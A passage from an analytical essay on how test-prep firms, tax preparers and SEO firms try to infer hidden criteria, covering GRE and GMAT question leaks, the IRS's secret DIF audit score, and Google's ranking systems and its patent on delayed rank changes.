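The settlement bound one company, which was well known and could be sued. It did not address examinees sharing questions among themselves, which the two ETS developers had feared in 1992.

By 2002, examinees were posting questions from the computerized GRE on Chinese- and Korean-language websites. ETS began to investigate after graduate deans complained that some applicants with high verbal scores knew little English. ETS compared scores in more than 40 countries and found suspicious rises only in China (including Hong Kong), Taiwan and South Korea. On a scale from 200 to 800, the average verbal score had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002).

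ETS announced that it would stop giving the computerized General Test in these places from October 1, 2002. It replaced testing six days a week with two paper tests, in November and the following March. ETS would use each paper test only once, according to its press release, which CERNET, China's education network, reprinted in *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002). John Yopp, the ETS vice president in charge, told The Dartmouth that ETS had looked for a way to keep the computerized test secure there and "couldn't find any solutions". ETS kept using the computerized test everywhere else, although anyone who could read Chinese or Korean could open the same websites from anywhere.

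A website of this kind needs no plan and very few contributors. About 55,000 people a year took the GRE in the affected places. If only one in a hundred had posted ten questions each, the sites would have needed about six and a half weeks to collect the 68 reports that uncover 82% of the 400-question bank in the earlier example. Kaplan had to pay for its employees' tests and travel, while the websites got their reports from people who were taking the test anyway.

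The number of people who used the sites is much less certain. ETS inferred the cheating from average scores and didn't know how many examinees were involved. If the sites caused the whole 100-point rise in China, and each user gained 200 points, half of all examinees there used them. If some of the rise came from better teaching or stronger applicants, fewer did. A graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*, objected that most people studied for themselves and that the share of cheats was "not especially big". Whatever the share, admissions officers could no longer tell honest scores from dishonest ones, so the leak also hurt honest applicants.

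ScoreTop was a website for people preparing for the GMAT, the business-school admissions test. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008) reports that for five years the site charged $30 a month for access to test questions, including some still in use. Examinees had apparently memorized the questions and supplied them to the site. The GMAT's makers refreshed the pool from time to time but reused each question for at least several weeks, so subscribers had enough time to benefit from them.

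In June 2008 the Graduate Management Admission Council, which owns the GMAT, announced that it had won a $2.35 million copyright judgment against ScoreTop. The court also let the council seize the site's records, including data that identified users. More than 6,000 people risked losing their scores, though by July the council was known to have cancelled only one. It said it would look first at those who had supplied live questions. Such records help an intermediary learn a criterion, but here the council could also use them to identify people to investigate.

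Field argues in a law-review article that copyright should have at best a limited role in protecting reused test questions, because a question is meant to collect information about the examinee, not to spread information to readers. A judgment also comes late; ScoreTop had been selling access for five years, far longer than any one question was likely to stay in use.

### How much a team of thieves can take

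Researchers have simulated such theft to find out which methods of selecting questions resist it best. A 2006 study by Yi and colleagues compared three methods. The most vulnerable one picks the most informative question and limits exposure with the Sympson-Hetter procedure. After finding the most informative question, the program makes a random draw to decide whether to use it or move on to the next most informative. The test maker runs simulations beforehand to set the odds for each question, so that no question appears in more than a chosen share of tests.

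A simple example shows how much of the problem such a cap leaves unsolved. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* uses a pool of 400 questions, a test of 40, and a cap of 20%, settings based partly on the work of Yi and colleagues. In the worst case under these settings, the program uses 200 good questions up to the cap and never uses the other 200. The table shows how much of her test the next examinee would then recognize, on average, if every thief remembered everything and each test was drawn independently.

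| Thieves | Half the pool used, each question in 20% of tests | All 400 questions used equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |

The cap stops any question from appearing in most tests, but it allows many questions to appear in a fifth of them, and ten thieves are enough to collect nearly all of those. Using every question in the pool equally often would only slow the thieves down, since they could still collect 89% of the pool in 21 sittings.

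Real thieves of test questions are more likely to forget some questions than others. A University of Illinois thesis, *Conspiracy Theory*, found that whether examinees remembered a whole question depended on their ability and on features of the question, including its length, difficulty and type. Short, striking questions may therefore leak first, even if long ones appear just as often.

Early theft did the most damage in that study, probably because more people take the test afterwards. Suppose 500 people take it every day and the pool stays in use for 60 days. A list compiled on the first day could help up to 29,500 later examinees, while one compiled on day 50 could help 5,000. Early theft also gives an intermediary time to see which parts of the pool its list is missing and to send more people to collect them.

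The average security of a question pool over its life can mislead a test maker. A pool that leaks in its first week is of little use for the remaining weeks, and the test maker may not notice until scores have risen.

### What the countermeasures cost

The surest defense is to use each question only once, as ETS did with its paper tests in East Asia, but this means fewer test dates and longer waits for examinees. After the 2002 leaks, ETS also spent four years and $12 million thoroughly revising the GRE, then abandoned the revision. Its spokesman explained in *GRE Revisions Scrapped* that there weren't enough seats and test centers for all students. At that time, ETS gave the GRE more than 250 times a year.

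**Larger pools** cost money, since someone has to write every question and try it out before it counts. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," Cole said in 1994. Given Wainer's finding about how fast a pool would have to grow, test makers seem unlikely to keep up. Software that generates questions from templates should make them much cheaper. But *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of these methods, notes that adaptive tests then have to limit the exposure of each template as well as each question. A coaching company that has worked out 20 templates may be able to prepare students for a thousand questions generated from them.

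The benefit of rotating question pools depends on how the test maker does it. Suppose it splits a bank of 400 questions into four pools of 100, uses them one after another, and gives each examinee 30 questions from the current pool. Five sittings reveal 83% of that pool, compared with 22 sittings for a similar share of the undivided bank. Thieves learn each pool sooner, but what they know becomes useless when the next pool replaces it. Rotation therefore protects the test only if the test maker changes pools quickly and doesn't bring back a pool that has leaked.

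If all four pools are in use at once, the damage depends on which pools the thieves get. Four thieves who get the same pool learn 76% of it, but only a quarter of later examinees will get that pool, so the average examinee recognizes 19% of her test. If each thief gets a different pool, she recognizes 30%. With a single large pool, she would recognize 27%. Splitting the bank therefore helps against a group that takes the test in one place on one day, if everyone there gets the same pool, but it can make theft more effective if the group spreads out. Kaplan's employees did spread out, going to nine cities over several weeks.

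Exposure limits reduce precision because the program can't always use its best question. In the model above, four well-matched questions with a discrimination of 1 provide as much information as one with a discrimination of 2. If the program can't use many of its best questions, the test must be longer or its scores will be less accurate. The loss can be small when the pool has good substitutes. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* reports that making some questions ineligible for some examinees controlled exposure with a negligible loss of accuracy. Adding randomness at the start of a test loses little precision, because the program's estimate of ability is still too rough to reliably identify the best question.

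Recent methods still leave a good deal of overlap between students' tests. *CodeGENCAT* (2026) compares several ways of choosing problems for an adaptive programming test. With the best method, two students had about 25% of their questions in common after five questions, and half the questions each went to no more than 12.8% of students. A rival method lowered this figure to 6.4% but had a higher overlap. A test maker who checks only how many students see the typical question can miss the few questions that nearly everyone sees.

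**Detection** allows a test maker to keep using a pool until there are signs of a leak. One approach is to monitor each question and retire it if more people answer it correctly than their performance on the rest of the test would predict, since it has probably leaked. Exposure alone is a poor guide because, as Zara (2006) notes in *Defining Item Compromise*, it is only probabilistically linked to leakage. A question could leak the first time anyone sees it.

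A test maker needs data to detect leaks, just as test takers need data to uncover a hidden criterion. Suppose half of examinees normally answer a question correctly, and 100 people see it each day. If a fifth of them have learned the answer in advance, the share of correct answers rises to 60%. The test maker then needs about 196 answers, or two days of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If only one in 50 has learned the answer, the share rises to 51%, and the test maker needs about 19,600 answers, which takes more than six months. The test maker would therefore detect a leak through a public website quickly, but could miss one through a coaching company with a few discreet clients for as long as the question pool is in use.

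The other approach is to monitor how long each examinee takes to answer, because people who already know a question tend to answer it unusually fast. Bungaro and colleagues use this to intervene during the test, whereas most earlier methods flag cheating only afterwards. After every answer, their program estimates how fast the examinee generally works and compares her time on each question with the time that speed would predict. It squares the differences, scales them and adds them up. When the sum is larger than chance would normally produce, the program starts drawing her questions from a more secure pool. In their simulations, this made the ability estimates for cheaters much more accurate and left those for honest examinees unaffected.

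The method cannot distinguish someone who already knows every question and answers them all quickly from someone who just works fast. The researchers therefore added a separate check on speed early in the test, but a cheat could presumably still slow down on purpose.

False alarms are common with any such method. If 5% of 1,000 examinees cheat and a single check wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags about 48 honest people, nearly as many as the number of cheaters. Bungaro and colleagues deliberately don't penalize flagged examinees, so an honest one just gets different questions. But the test maker has to pay for the secure pool, and everyone the program diverts to it, honest or not, can remember some of its questions.

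## Tax preparers and the secret audit score

People who take the GRE see its questions and can repeat some of them afterwards. Taxpayers see much less of how the IRS decides whom to audit, because the IRS keeps both its scoring formula and each return's score secret.

Tax preparers still sell advice on keeping the score low. Some of it is probably sound, but no published study seems to show that anyone outside the IRS has recovered the formula. The IRS and its watchdog have disclosed enough about how the agency selects returns to explain why that would be difficult.

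### How the IRS scores a return

The IRS calls its formula the discriminant function, or DIF. The fullest public description is in *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level Could Enhance Examination Productivity* (2019), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. The DIF score predicts how likely an audit is to change the tax significantly. Its inputs include individual lines of the return, ratios between lines, and combinations of lines. It rates the return as a whole, so it doesn't identify which line is wrong.

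The IRS first sorts returns into examination classes by income or assets, and may keep returns that report a business or a farm apart from those that don't. An IRS manual from 2006 explains that the IRS scores different items in each class and adds the item scores together:

DIF score = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Here s₁ is the score for the first of k items, s₂ the score for the second, and so on. Scores from different classes aren't comparable, so an intermediary would have to work out a separate formula for each class.

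The IRS derives the item scores from its National Research Program, in which auditors thoroughly examine a random sample of returns. The sample has to be random because auditing only high-scoring returns would teach the IRS little about the bad returns that the formula misses. *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests*, an IRS study by Masken, puts the sample at less than 0.01% of returns.

Random research audits limit how long preparers could exploit a weak spot in the formula. Some of their clients might be selected, and the IRS could then raise the score for returns that exploited it. But if 10,000 people used the same trick, fewer than one a year, on average, would face a research audit.

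TIGTA recommended that the IRS also use the results of its ordinary audits to improve the formulas. The IRS disagreed, saying it already updated them regularly from the research audits. By April 2019 it had replaced the formulas for 10 of the 11 classes TIGTA had studied with new ones based on returns filed in 2015. A preparer who had spent those four years inferring one of the formulas would probably have found it out of date, although some item scores may have changed little.

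Under section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code (26 U.S.C.), no law requires the IRS to disclose the standards it uses to select returns for examination. In an opinion reproduced in Ezel's *DIF examination score could be withheld under section 6103*, the IRS's lawyers concluded that an individual return's score counts as such a standard. The IRS can therefore withhold the score even in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

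Individual scores need protecting because they would reveal a lot about the formula. Suppose each item score were a dollar amount multiplied by a fixed weight. Someone who knew which 50 items counted could then calculate all 50 weights from the scores of 50 suitably different returns. The real formulas include ratios and combinations, so working them out would take more returns, but far fewer than if the only feedback were "audited" or "not audited".

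### From a high score to an audit

Experienced examiners screen the returns in each class, starting with the highest scores. They decide whether to audit a return, which issues to begin with, and who should do the work. According to TIGTA, the IRS mostly selects returns from the top 2% to 3% of scores.

The IRS warns its screeners that the items they notice may not have contributed to the score, and that a missing item can matter as much as one that is present. An auditor's first questions therefore reflect what looked wrong to a screener. A preparer who records those questions learns about the screener's judgment, but only indirectly about the scoring formula.

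The cutoff depends on where the taxpayer lives. Before November 2014, the IRS used one national cutoff for each class and screened few returns that scored below it. Since then, it has set a separate cutoff for each class in each of its seven regions, so two returns with the same score can be treated differently if they come from different regions.

Many returns that the IRS selects by score are never audited. In fiscal year 2016, its field offices closed 37,236 individual returns selected this way, 11,212 of them (30%) without an examination. They dropped 8,151 of those because they had more returns than they could handle. Two years earlier, field offices had dropped 41%. The preparer of a dropped return hears nothing, just as he would if the return had scored low.

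TIGTA also tested whether audits of the highest-scoring returns added the most tax. It took 3,430 audited returns the IRS had selected by score, divided each of the 11 classes into four score ranges, and compared the average tax added. In seven classes, the highest range didn't produce the largest average. But one class had only 25 returns, and a few very large results could distort the averages in others. The IRS objected that nearly all the returns came from the top 2% or 3%. A formula can separate that group well from everyone else and still rank poorly within it. The ranking at the top hardly matters to a preparer, who wants his clients below the cutoff.

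### Audits that bypass the score

A score explains only some audits. TIGTA's figures show why the IRS selected the individual returns whose audits its field agents closed in fiscal year 2016:

| Reason for selection | Audits closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High DIF score | 25,834 | 25% |
| Offshore accounts or other international issues | 17,059 | 17% |
| Random research sample | 16,904 | 17% |
| Signs of unreported income | 9,802 | 10% |
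| High income or wealth | 4,908 | 5% |
| Suspect preparers and promoters of tax schemes | 2,601 | 3% |
| All other reasons | 25,235 | 25% |

The IRS does score-based audits with the staff time left over from its other programs, so their share varies. It was 38% in fiscal year 2014. According to another report, carried by Tax Notes, the same division selects most of its returns by DIF. The share evidently depends on the year and on which audits one counts.

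The IRS conducts many other audits by mail. It uses a separate model to score claims of the earned income tax credit (EITC), which goes to workers with low incomes, and that model uses data about the claimant's dependents. The IRS also matches returns against the forms that employers and banks file, and contacts taxpayers about discrepancies. It reports closing 987,460 such cases in fiscal year 2025, about twice the number of audits. If a client who only forgot to report some interest tells her preparer she was "audited," he may look for the reason in the wrong part of her return.

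The outcome of an audit doesn't reveal much about how the IRS selected the return, either. In fiscal year 2016, 12% of score-based field audits ended without a change in tax, compared with 13% of random research audits. The figures may be so close because research audits are more thorough and find more small errors. Whatever the reason, a preparer can't conclude that the IRS selected a return for its DIF score just because the auditor found a mistake.

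### How much a preparer could learn

The IRS audited 3.9% of people with incomes of $5 million to $10 million for tax year 2021, but those returns are several years old. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS started roughly 307,000 individual audits. That equals about 0.19% of the 162.8 million individual returns it processed, a count from WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026), and is about half the average rate for tax years 2015 through 2023. Taxgirl reports that the IRS also started fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000, about 43,000 in fiscal year 2025, down from 58,000 the year before.

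Most preparers don't prepare many returns. The preparers in Masken's study, who did a lot of small-business returns, averaged 250 to 280 individual returns a year, and half did fewer than about 180. At the 2025 audit rate, a preparer with 250 ordinary clients would see one audit about every two years.

Audits that bypass the score make learning even slower. Suppose the overall audit rate is 0.4%, and a quarter of the audits come from the score. If a deduction multiplies a client's risk of a score-based audit by five, that risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The risk of an audit for other reasons remains 0.3%, so the client's total risk only doubles, from 0.4% to 0.8%. By the earlier calculation for rare feedback, detecting that difference takes about 5,850 returns with the deduction and as many without it. A preparer with 250 clients, half of whom claim the deduction, would need about 47 years.

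A national chain or a software company could collect that many returns in one season. It would also need to know which returns led to audits. The IRS writes to the taxpayer and sends a copy to a representative only if the taxpayer has filed a power of attorney form. A company that relied on customers to report their audits would miss some, and the customers who reported them might not be typical.

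Even a company with complete records would learn only which features of a return go with a higher audit risk. To reconstruct the formula, it would have to separate the effect of the score from the effects of screeners, regional cutoffs and the IRS's other reasons for auditing people. But it might not need the formula, because it could give clients useful advice if it reliably knew that a deduction doubled the audit risk.

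### What preparers sell

Tax preparers usually turn what they learn into a list of warning signs. For *AP Exclusive*, a 2013 news report, Ohlemacher asked people in the business what produces a high score. Bob Meighan, a vice president of the tax-software company TurboTax, gave the example of $8,000 in charitable gifts on an income of $50,000. Elizabeth Maresca, a former IRS lawyer, described a client who earned about $40,000 and claimed $25,000 in work expenses.

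These examples fit the IRS's disclosure that the formula includes ratios between lines. But they would look odd to almost anyone, including a screener who had never seen the score. Ohlemacher wrote only that preparers and former IRS employees "believe they have a pretty good idea" of what raises the score. Maresca may have known more from her time at the IRS than any preparer could infer from clients' audits.

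The best evidence about actual scores in the same report came from researchers for the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, who had access to confidential scores for sole proprietors' 2009 returns. High scores were more common among owners of construction and real estate rental companies, and low scores among lawyers, accountants and architects. The researchers also found clusters of high scores in more than 350 communities, although the formula doesn't use the taxpayer's city. Anyone could read these results in the advocate's report to Congress, so a preparer who repeats them hasn't inferred anything from his clients.

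BARBRI (2025), a legal education company, advertised a 110-minute webinar on how the IRS selects returns, including whether rounded numbers or a home office raise the DIF score. It promised that the presenter, a tax lawyer and accountant with more than 20 years of practice before the IRS, would reveal "red flags" and "best practices for evading IRS inquiries". The IRS has approved BARBRI to provide continuing education for preparers, but this doesn't mean it has confirmed the red flags. The webinar description cites the presenter's experience as evidence and gives no figures on how well the red flags predict audits.

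Other firms cite the number of audits they have handled. Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026* (2026), a page by a firm that has represented taxpayers in more than 400 audits, compares official figures with what the firm sees in practice. Such a firm may know a lot about how auditors behave, but people generally come to it after the IRS has selected them. If 60% of its clients had a home office, the firm would still need to know what share of similar people who weren't audited had one.

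Some tax software includes an **audit-risk meter**, which rates a return before the customer files it. A meter doesn't need the DIF formula, since it can compare a customer's deductions with those of other people at her income level. Its accuracy is easy to overstate because, at an audit rate of 0.4%, a meter that rated every return "low risk" would be right about 99.6% of the time. To show that a meter works, the seller would have to record the ratings when customers file, wait several years, and report what share of each risk group the IRS audited. A much higher audit rate in the high-risk group would show that the meter had some predictive value, but not that the seller knew the formula.

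Specialists have also said they know little about DIF. In Bloomberg Law's *IRS Uses Secret Computer Scores To Select Tax Returns for Auditing* (2011), Sean Atkins, a lawyer at the large firm Latham & Watkins, called it "highly secretive within the service", meaning within the IRS.

### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

Preparers affect how much tax people pay, but they can do this without knowing whom the IRS will audit. Klepper and Nagin (1989), in *The role of tax preparers in tax compliance*, and Klepper, Mazur and Nagin (1991), in *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance*, used results from the IRS's 1982 compliance audits. These audits were part of the program that supplied data for the DIF formulas at the time. According to *Seeking professional Advice*, both studies found that preparers reduced noncompliance on items with clear reporting rules. The 1989 study also found that they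 tended to increase it on ambiguous items. Klepper and Nagin measured ambiguity by how much the IRS's published rulings on an item varied.

Wages are a clear item because the employer also reports them to the IRS, so a preparer has little to gain from leaving them out. Whether a trip is deductible as business travel may be much less clear. If the preparer can cite a ruling that supports the deduction, he may persuade the auditor to accept it, or at least to waive a penalty.

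A preparer can learn to use ambiguity in tax law by reading the rulings, without having seen a single audit. So the studies give good reason to think that preparers use ambiguity in the law, but not that they have found weaknesses in the DIF formula. Differences between clients could also explain part of the pattern, since people with complicated affairs have more ambiguous items to report and more reason to hire a preparer.

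A preparer may also change what clients believe about their overall risk of an audit. Marchese and Venturini model taxpayers who would cheat if it paid but misjudge the probability of an audit. Preparers in an imperfectly competitive market correct the mistake only partly, because correcting it fully would be less profitable. Clients who overestimated the risk therefore still evade less than they would with accurate beliefs, and clients who underestimated it still evade more. A preparer can correct these beliefs if he knows roughly how many people the IRS audits, a number the IRS publishes every year.

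### What one client's trouble teaches the others

If preparers do learn from their clients' dealings with the IRS, something that happens to one client should affect the others. But clients of the same preparer may behave alike for several reasons:

- Someone who wants to evade tax may look for a preparer who doesn't ask questions. His clients would then resemble one another even if he told them nothing.
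- News that the IRS has visited one client may frighten the rest, which is ordinary deterrence.
- The preparer may have worked out what attracted the IRS's attention and told his other clients to avoid it. Only this would be learning the criterion.

Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues studied this problem with data from the Italian Revenue Agency. They asked in the title of an earlier version of their paper whether tax professionals were "Tax Evasion Facilitators or Information Hubs". A preparer could be both, and a correlation between his clients' returns can't show how much of the similarity comes from each role.

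Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), in *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, used a randomized experiment to rule out the first explanation. They worked with the IRS on 12,172 employers that an algorithm had flagged as likely to fall behind on tax deposits, mostly the payroll and income tax they withhold from wages. In early 2015 the IRS sent a revenue officer to 4,209 of them and a letter to 4,069, and left the other 3,894 alone. Employers that the algorithm flagged again in the next quarter got a second visit or letter.

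Visited employers paid an average of $3,686 more tax than employers in the control group in the first quarter after the visit, and about $10,200 more over the year. Each employer in the experiment shared a preparer with about 23 others. The visit had no clear effect on these other employers at first, but by the fourth quarter they were each paying an average of $243 more. This delay would make sense if preparers talked to most clients only a few times a year. Over the year, the other employers' extra payments came to about $12,300 per visit, or 1.2 times the effect on the visited employer. That total is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about $1,100 to $23,400.

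A visit to one client changed what the preparer's other clients paid, probably because the preparer passed something on. Boning and colleagues compared employers whose preparers had the same number of flagged clients, and chance decided which of those clients got a visit, so like-minded clients can't explain the change.

It is harder to say what preparers told their clients. The experiment measured tax deposits and did not involve DIF or income tax audits. A client might pay more out of fear after hearing that revenue officers were visiting people, or because they had learned that falling deposits led to visits, and the total amount paid doesn't show which.

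The letters told employers that their deposits had fallen, which was close to telling them what the IRS had noticed. If knowledge of the criterion had caused the spillover, the letters should have caused one too, but they had no measurable effect on the total tax that the preparers' other clients paid. News of an officer's visit therefore seems to have mattered more than the reason for it. The comparison isn't decisive, because the letters barely affected the employers who received them, and many of those employers may never have mentioned the letter to their preparers.

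Boning and colleagues also looked for effects on the preparation firm's other clients, about 98 employers on average, and found none, so there is no sign that preparers in a firm pooled what they heard. But if only the visited client's own preparer had passed on the news, and all his clients were clients of the firm, the average effect across the 98 employers would have been about $57 in the fourth quarter. The estimate was $23 with a standard error of $80, so the experiment couldn't have detected a spillover of that size.

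### The IRS pools returns too

The IRS can also pool a preparer's returns from all his clients, because since 2011 everyone who prepares individual returns for pay has had to register and put an identification number on each one. It can then compare that preparer's returns with those of other preparers. Preparers can't make that comparison unless they share their records.

Masken's study used these numbers to find preparers whose returns looked suspicious. The IRS built a model from its research audits to detect errors on Schedule C, the form on which sole proprietors report business income. It then applied the model to every Schedule C in each preparer's pool. A preparer qualified for the study if he prepared at least 20 of these forms, at least 15% of his returns included one, and the model flagged at least 51% of the forms. In the first year, about 9,600 preparers qualified after the IRS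 removed those whom other offices were already investigating.

A pool of returns gives the IRS much more information than a single return does. Suppose the model flags 30% of all Schedule C forms, and a preparer with 80 of them has 60% flagged. If his clients were a random sample of business owners, that share would be almost six standard deviations above the expected 30%. The IRS could rule out chance, but the preparer might simply have attracted clients who cheat. Masken concedes that it is virtually impossible to tell whether the preparer or the client is responsible.

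The IRS chose at random which preparers to visit or write to, and counted a visit or letter as successful if the share of the preparer's clients who were flagged fell by at least five percentage points. In the first year, the success rate was 12 points higher among visited preparers than in their control group. A letter about their duty to check clients' information raised it by 7 points, and a letter that also recommended a course raised it by 8. A visit cost over $100 and a letter less than $1, so the IRS later dropped the visits.

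Masken also looked at clients whom the model had flagged in both years and whose preparers had improved enough to count as successes. Of these clients, 22% left their preparer after a visit, compared with 26% in the control group. Masken took this as a sign that preparers had driven the noncompliance, since clients who were behind the errors might have left for a more obliging preparer.

The improvement may have another explanation, because the IRS measured success with the same model it had used to choose the preparers. During the visits, its agents discussed problems they had found on the preparers' Schedule C forms, which taught the preparers something about what the IRS looks for. Some may have corrected their clients' returns, while others may have changed only what the model could detect. Thorough audits of a random sample of returns from both groups could have distinguished these two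 responses.

Pooling by preparer may also help explain who gets audited. Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias* describes work that Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher, presented in 2023. He had coauthored a Stanford-led study that found the IRS was up to 4.7 times as likely to audit Black taxpayers as others in tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it.

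In follow-up research, Hertz and his colleagues used a list of preparers whom the IRS had identified as unscrupulous through a tracking program that began in 2005. These preparers filed 17 million of the 160 million returns in 2019, and about 6 million of the 26 million that claimed the EITC. They drew a disproportionate share of their clients from minority communities. When the researchers left out these preparers' returns, the racial gap in audit rates fell by about 21%.

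That doesn't mean the IRS audited people because of who prepared their returns, since bad preparers may file returns that would look suspicious under anyone's name. Most of the gap also remained after the researchers excluded those preparers' returns. Hertz pointed to other causes, including errors in the data the IRS uses to guess where children live and how they are related to the claimants. Weekly audit targets had also led the IRS to go too far down its ranking in some weeks, so a claimant's chance of an audit could depend on which week the IRS processed her return. Better scheduling has largely fixed this problem.

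Sometimes, though, the IRS audits clients because of their preparer. Masken writes that an audit of a preparer typically involves auditing about 30 of his clients. A preparer who usually sees one audit every two years would then see 30 at once, which could badly mislead him about any deduction that many of his clients claim.

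## Search optimization firms and Google's ranking

The owner of a website can type a query into Google and immediately see where her page ranks, whereas a tax preparer may wait years to learn whether the IRS will audit a return. Her competitors can also see the ranking, as can any firm that wants to study it, even if she isn't a client.

Each look at a page of search results can also reveal more than an audit result does. Ten results can appear in about 3.6 million different orders, so one page could carry as much information as 22 yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities. An audit result carries far less than one such answer. The real figure for search is far below 22 because the order usually changes little from one day to the next, but anyone can check the results again each day.

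Search engine optimization (SEO) firms try to move their clients' pages up in the results. One of the best known, Moz, began as a consultancy in 2003 and grew to more than 35,000 paying software customers, according to SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024), a blog post by Moz's co-founder Rand Fishkin. There is no sign that any SEO firm, even one with that many customers, has recovered Google's formula. The firms can see every page's position but only some of the information Google uses to decide it.

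### What Google publishes and what it keeps back

Google publishes a guide to its more notable ranking systems. According to the guide, they mostly rank individual pages but also use signals about whole sites. When Google (2022) introduced the guide, it defined "updates" as changes to these systems. It announces many updates, so SEO firms know when to look for a change, but it doesn't publish how much each signal counts.

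A fuller account of what is missing comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), partly redacted notes of a call between Kim, lawyers and an academic expert during the department's antitrust case against Google. Kim described three basic signals:

- anchors, the links that point to a page from other pages
- body, the words on the page
- clicks, meaning how long searchers stayed on the page before they returned to the results

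Google combines them into a score for how relevant a page is to the query. A separate quality score measures how trustworthy the page is. This score stays largely the same across queries and depends mostly on the site.

Engineers design nearly all the signals by hand, so that they know what to fix when something breaks. They look at the data, choose an S-shaped curve or another function, and work out where its threshold should lie. A simple S-shaped curve is

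contribution to the score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

Here x is the raw measurement, t is the threshold, and k sets how steep the curve is at the threshold. Suppose x is a number of links, t is 100 and k is 0.1. Going from 10 links to 20 then adds almost nothing to the score, while going from 95 to 105 adds about 0.24. Even with accurate measurements, an SEO firm that experimented on a small site would conclude that links don't matter, and one that experimented on a medium-sized site would conclude that they matter a great deal.

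### Tracking ranks and comparing dates

SEO firms start with rank-tracking software, which runs the same queries every day and records where clients' and competitors' pages appear. If pages belonging to 300 unrelated clients drop on the same day, Google has probably changed something. An owner who could see only her own page drop would have to consider whether the page itself was the cause.

An announced update gives firms a date on which to split these records, so they can look for what the losing sites share that the winning sites lack. But other things change at the same time. Rubix Studios, a web firm, reports that Google's August 2025 spam update ran from August 26 to September 22. In early September, many sites recorded sharp drops in impressions, the number of times Google shows a site's pages in its results. Around then, Google also removed a setting, num=100, that let anyone load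 100 results on one page. Rank trackers had used it, and their automated searches had probably counted as impressions. If so, some sites seemed to lose visibility even though human searchers saw no difference. Search Engine Roundtable (2025), a trade news site, also reported that rankings were highly volatile after the update, so the end date was also an unreliable point at which to split the records.

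The removal of num=100 also made feedback harder to collect, because a tracker now has to load ten pages of ten results to get the top 100.

### How 10,000 pages can mislead

Firms can also compare many pages at one moment to see which features go with a high rank. Suppose a firm studies 10,000 pages to find out whether a box with the author's name and qualifications helps a page rank. Half the pages belong to well-known brands and half to little-known sites. In this example, Google ignores the box, but the brands are more likely to have one.

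| | Pages with a box | On the first page of results | Pages without a box | On the first page of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known brands | 4,000 | 1,600 (40%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |
| Little-known sites | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 4,000 | 400 (10%) |
| All pages | 5,000 | 1,700 (34%) | 5,000 | 800 (16%) |

Pages with a box are more than twice as likely to reach the first page of results, even though the box has no effect on ranking for either type of site. The gap is about 21 times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance. Studying a million pages would only make the firm more confident in its mistaken conclusion that the box helps.

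The firm could find the mistake by comparing brands with other brands, if it knew that brand was what mattered and could measure it. Often it can't, because Google may respond to how many people search for a site by name or how long they stay there, and an SEO firm has such data only for its own clients.

Pages with many links tend to rank high, but some of those links may be a result of the rank, since people also link to pages they find through Google.

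Fishkin suspects that something similar happened with "E-E-A-T", Google's shorthand for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Many SEO practitioners treat these qualities as things Google scores. He thinks they are more likely to be correlated with what Google uses than to be specific parts of its ranking systems.

### Changing pages on purpose

A controlled test removes the problem with the author box. The firm adds the box to a randomly chosen half of a set of similar pages and compares the change in rank between the two halves. Because the choice is random, brands will be about equally common in both.

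Positions also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the box, because competitors edit their pages and Google adjusts its systems. Suppose these movements accumulate like a random walk whose variance grows by 1 each day, with rank measured in positions. For 5% significance and 80% power, the firm needs

pages per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (size of the effect)²

If the box raises a page by one position and the firm compares ranks after a week, the variance is 7 and the firm needs about 110 pages in each group. A firm with many clients may have that many pages, but most site owners don't.

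Firms can reduce the noise by inventing a word, publishing a few pages that contain it, and searching for it, so that only their own pages appear in the results. These pages serve only to test the ranking, since ranking first for an invented word has no value in itself. But the factors that determine the order of pages nobody visits may matter little for a query that thousands of people type every day.

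From 2013 to 2015, Fishkin ran experiments on whether searches and clicks affect a page's rank. A firm can't test this by editing a page, because the test needs many people to search for something and click on a particular result. Asking for that takes a large audience, which an ordinary site owner doesn't have.

### A patent on confusing the experimenter

All these methods assume that a page's rank responds predictably to a change. Google has patented a method of making it respond unpredictably. Google first applied in June 2005, and the US patent office granted the patent, *Ranking documents* (2012), in August 2012. Search Engine Journal reports that the office approved a similar, updated patent in 2014.

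In an ordinary ranking system, a page that gains links moves to its new rank as soon as the system recomputes it. The spammer sees what the links achieved. The patented method inserts a "transition rank" between the old rank and the new one, and describes two main forms:

- With a damped response, the page climbs slowly and reaches its new rank after about 70 days.
- With an initially inverse response, the page falls for about 20 days after a change that should help it, then rises and settles at about 70 days.

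The patent compares the damped form to a weight on a spring with a shock absorber. In the standard equation for such a system,

acceleration of P = k₁(R − P) − k₂ × speed of P

P is the rank the public sees, R is the rank the page has earned, and k₁ and k₂ set how fast P approaches R and how far it overshoots.

The delay can also help Google identify spammers. A spammer may undo a change if the page falls, especially if a client complains, or add more links if the page doesn't move. Google can look for edits that follow the artificial movements, because someone who isn't watching the rank has no reason to make them. It can then give suspicious pages larger swings or random noise and see whether the owner reacts again.

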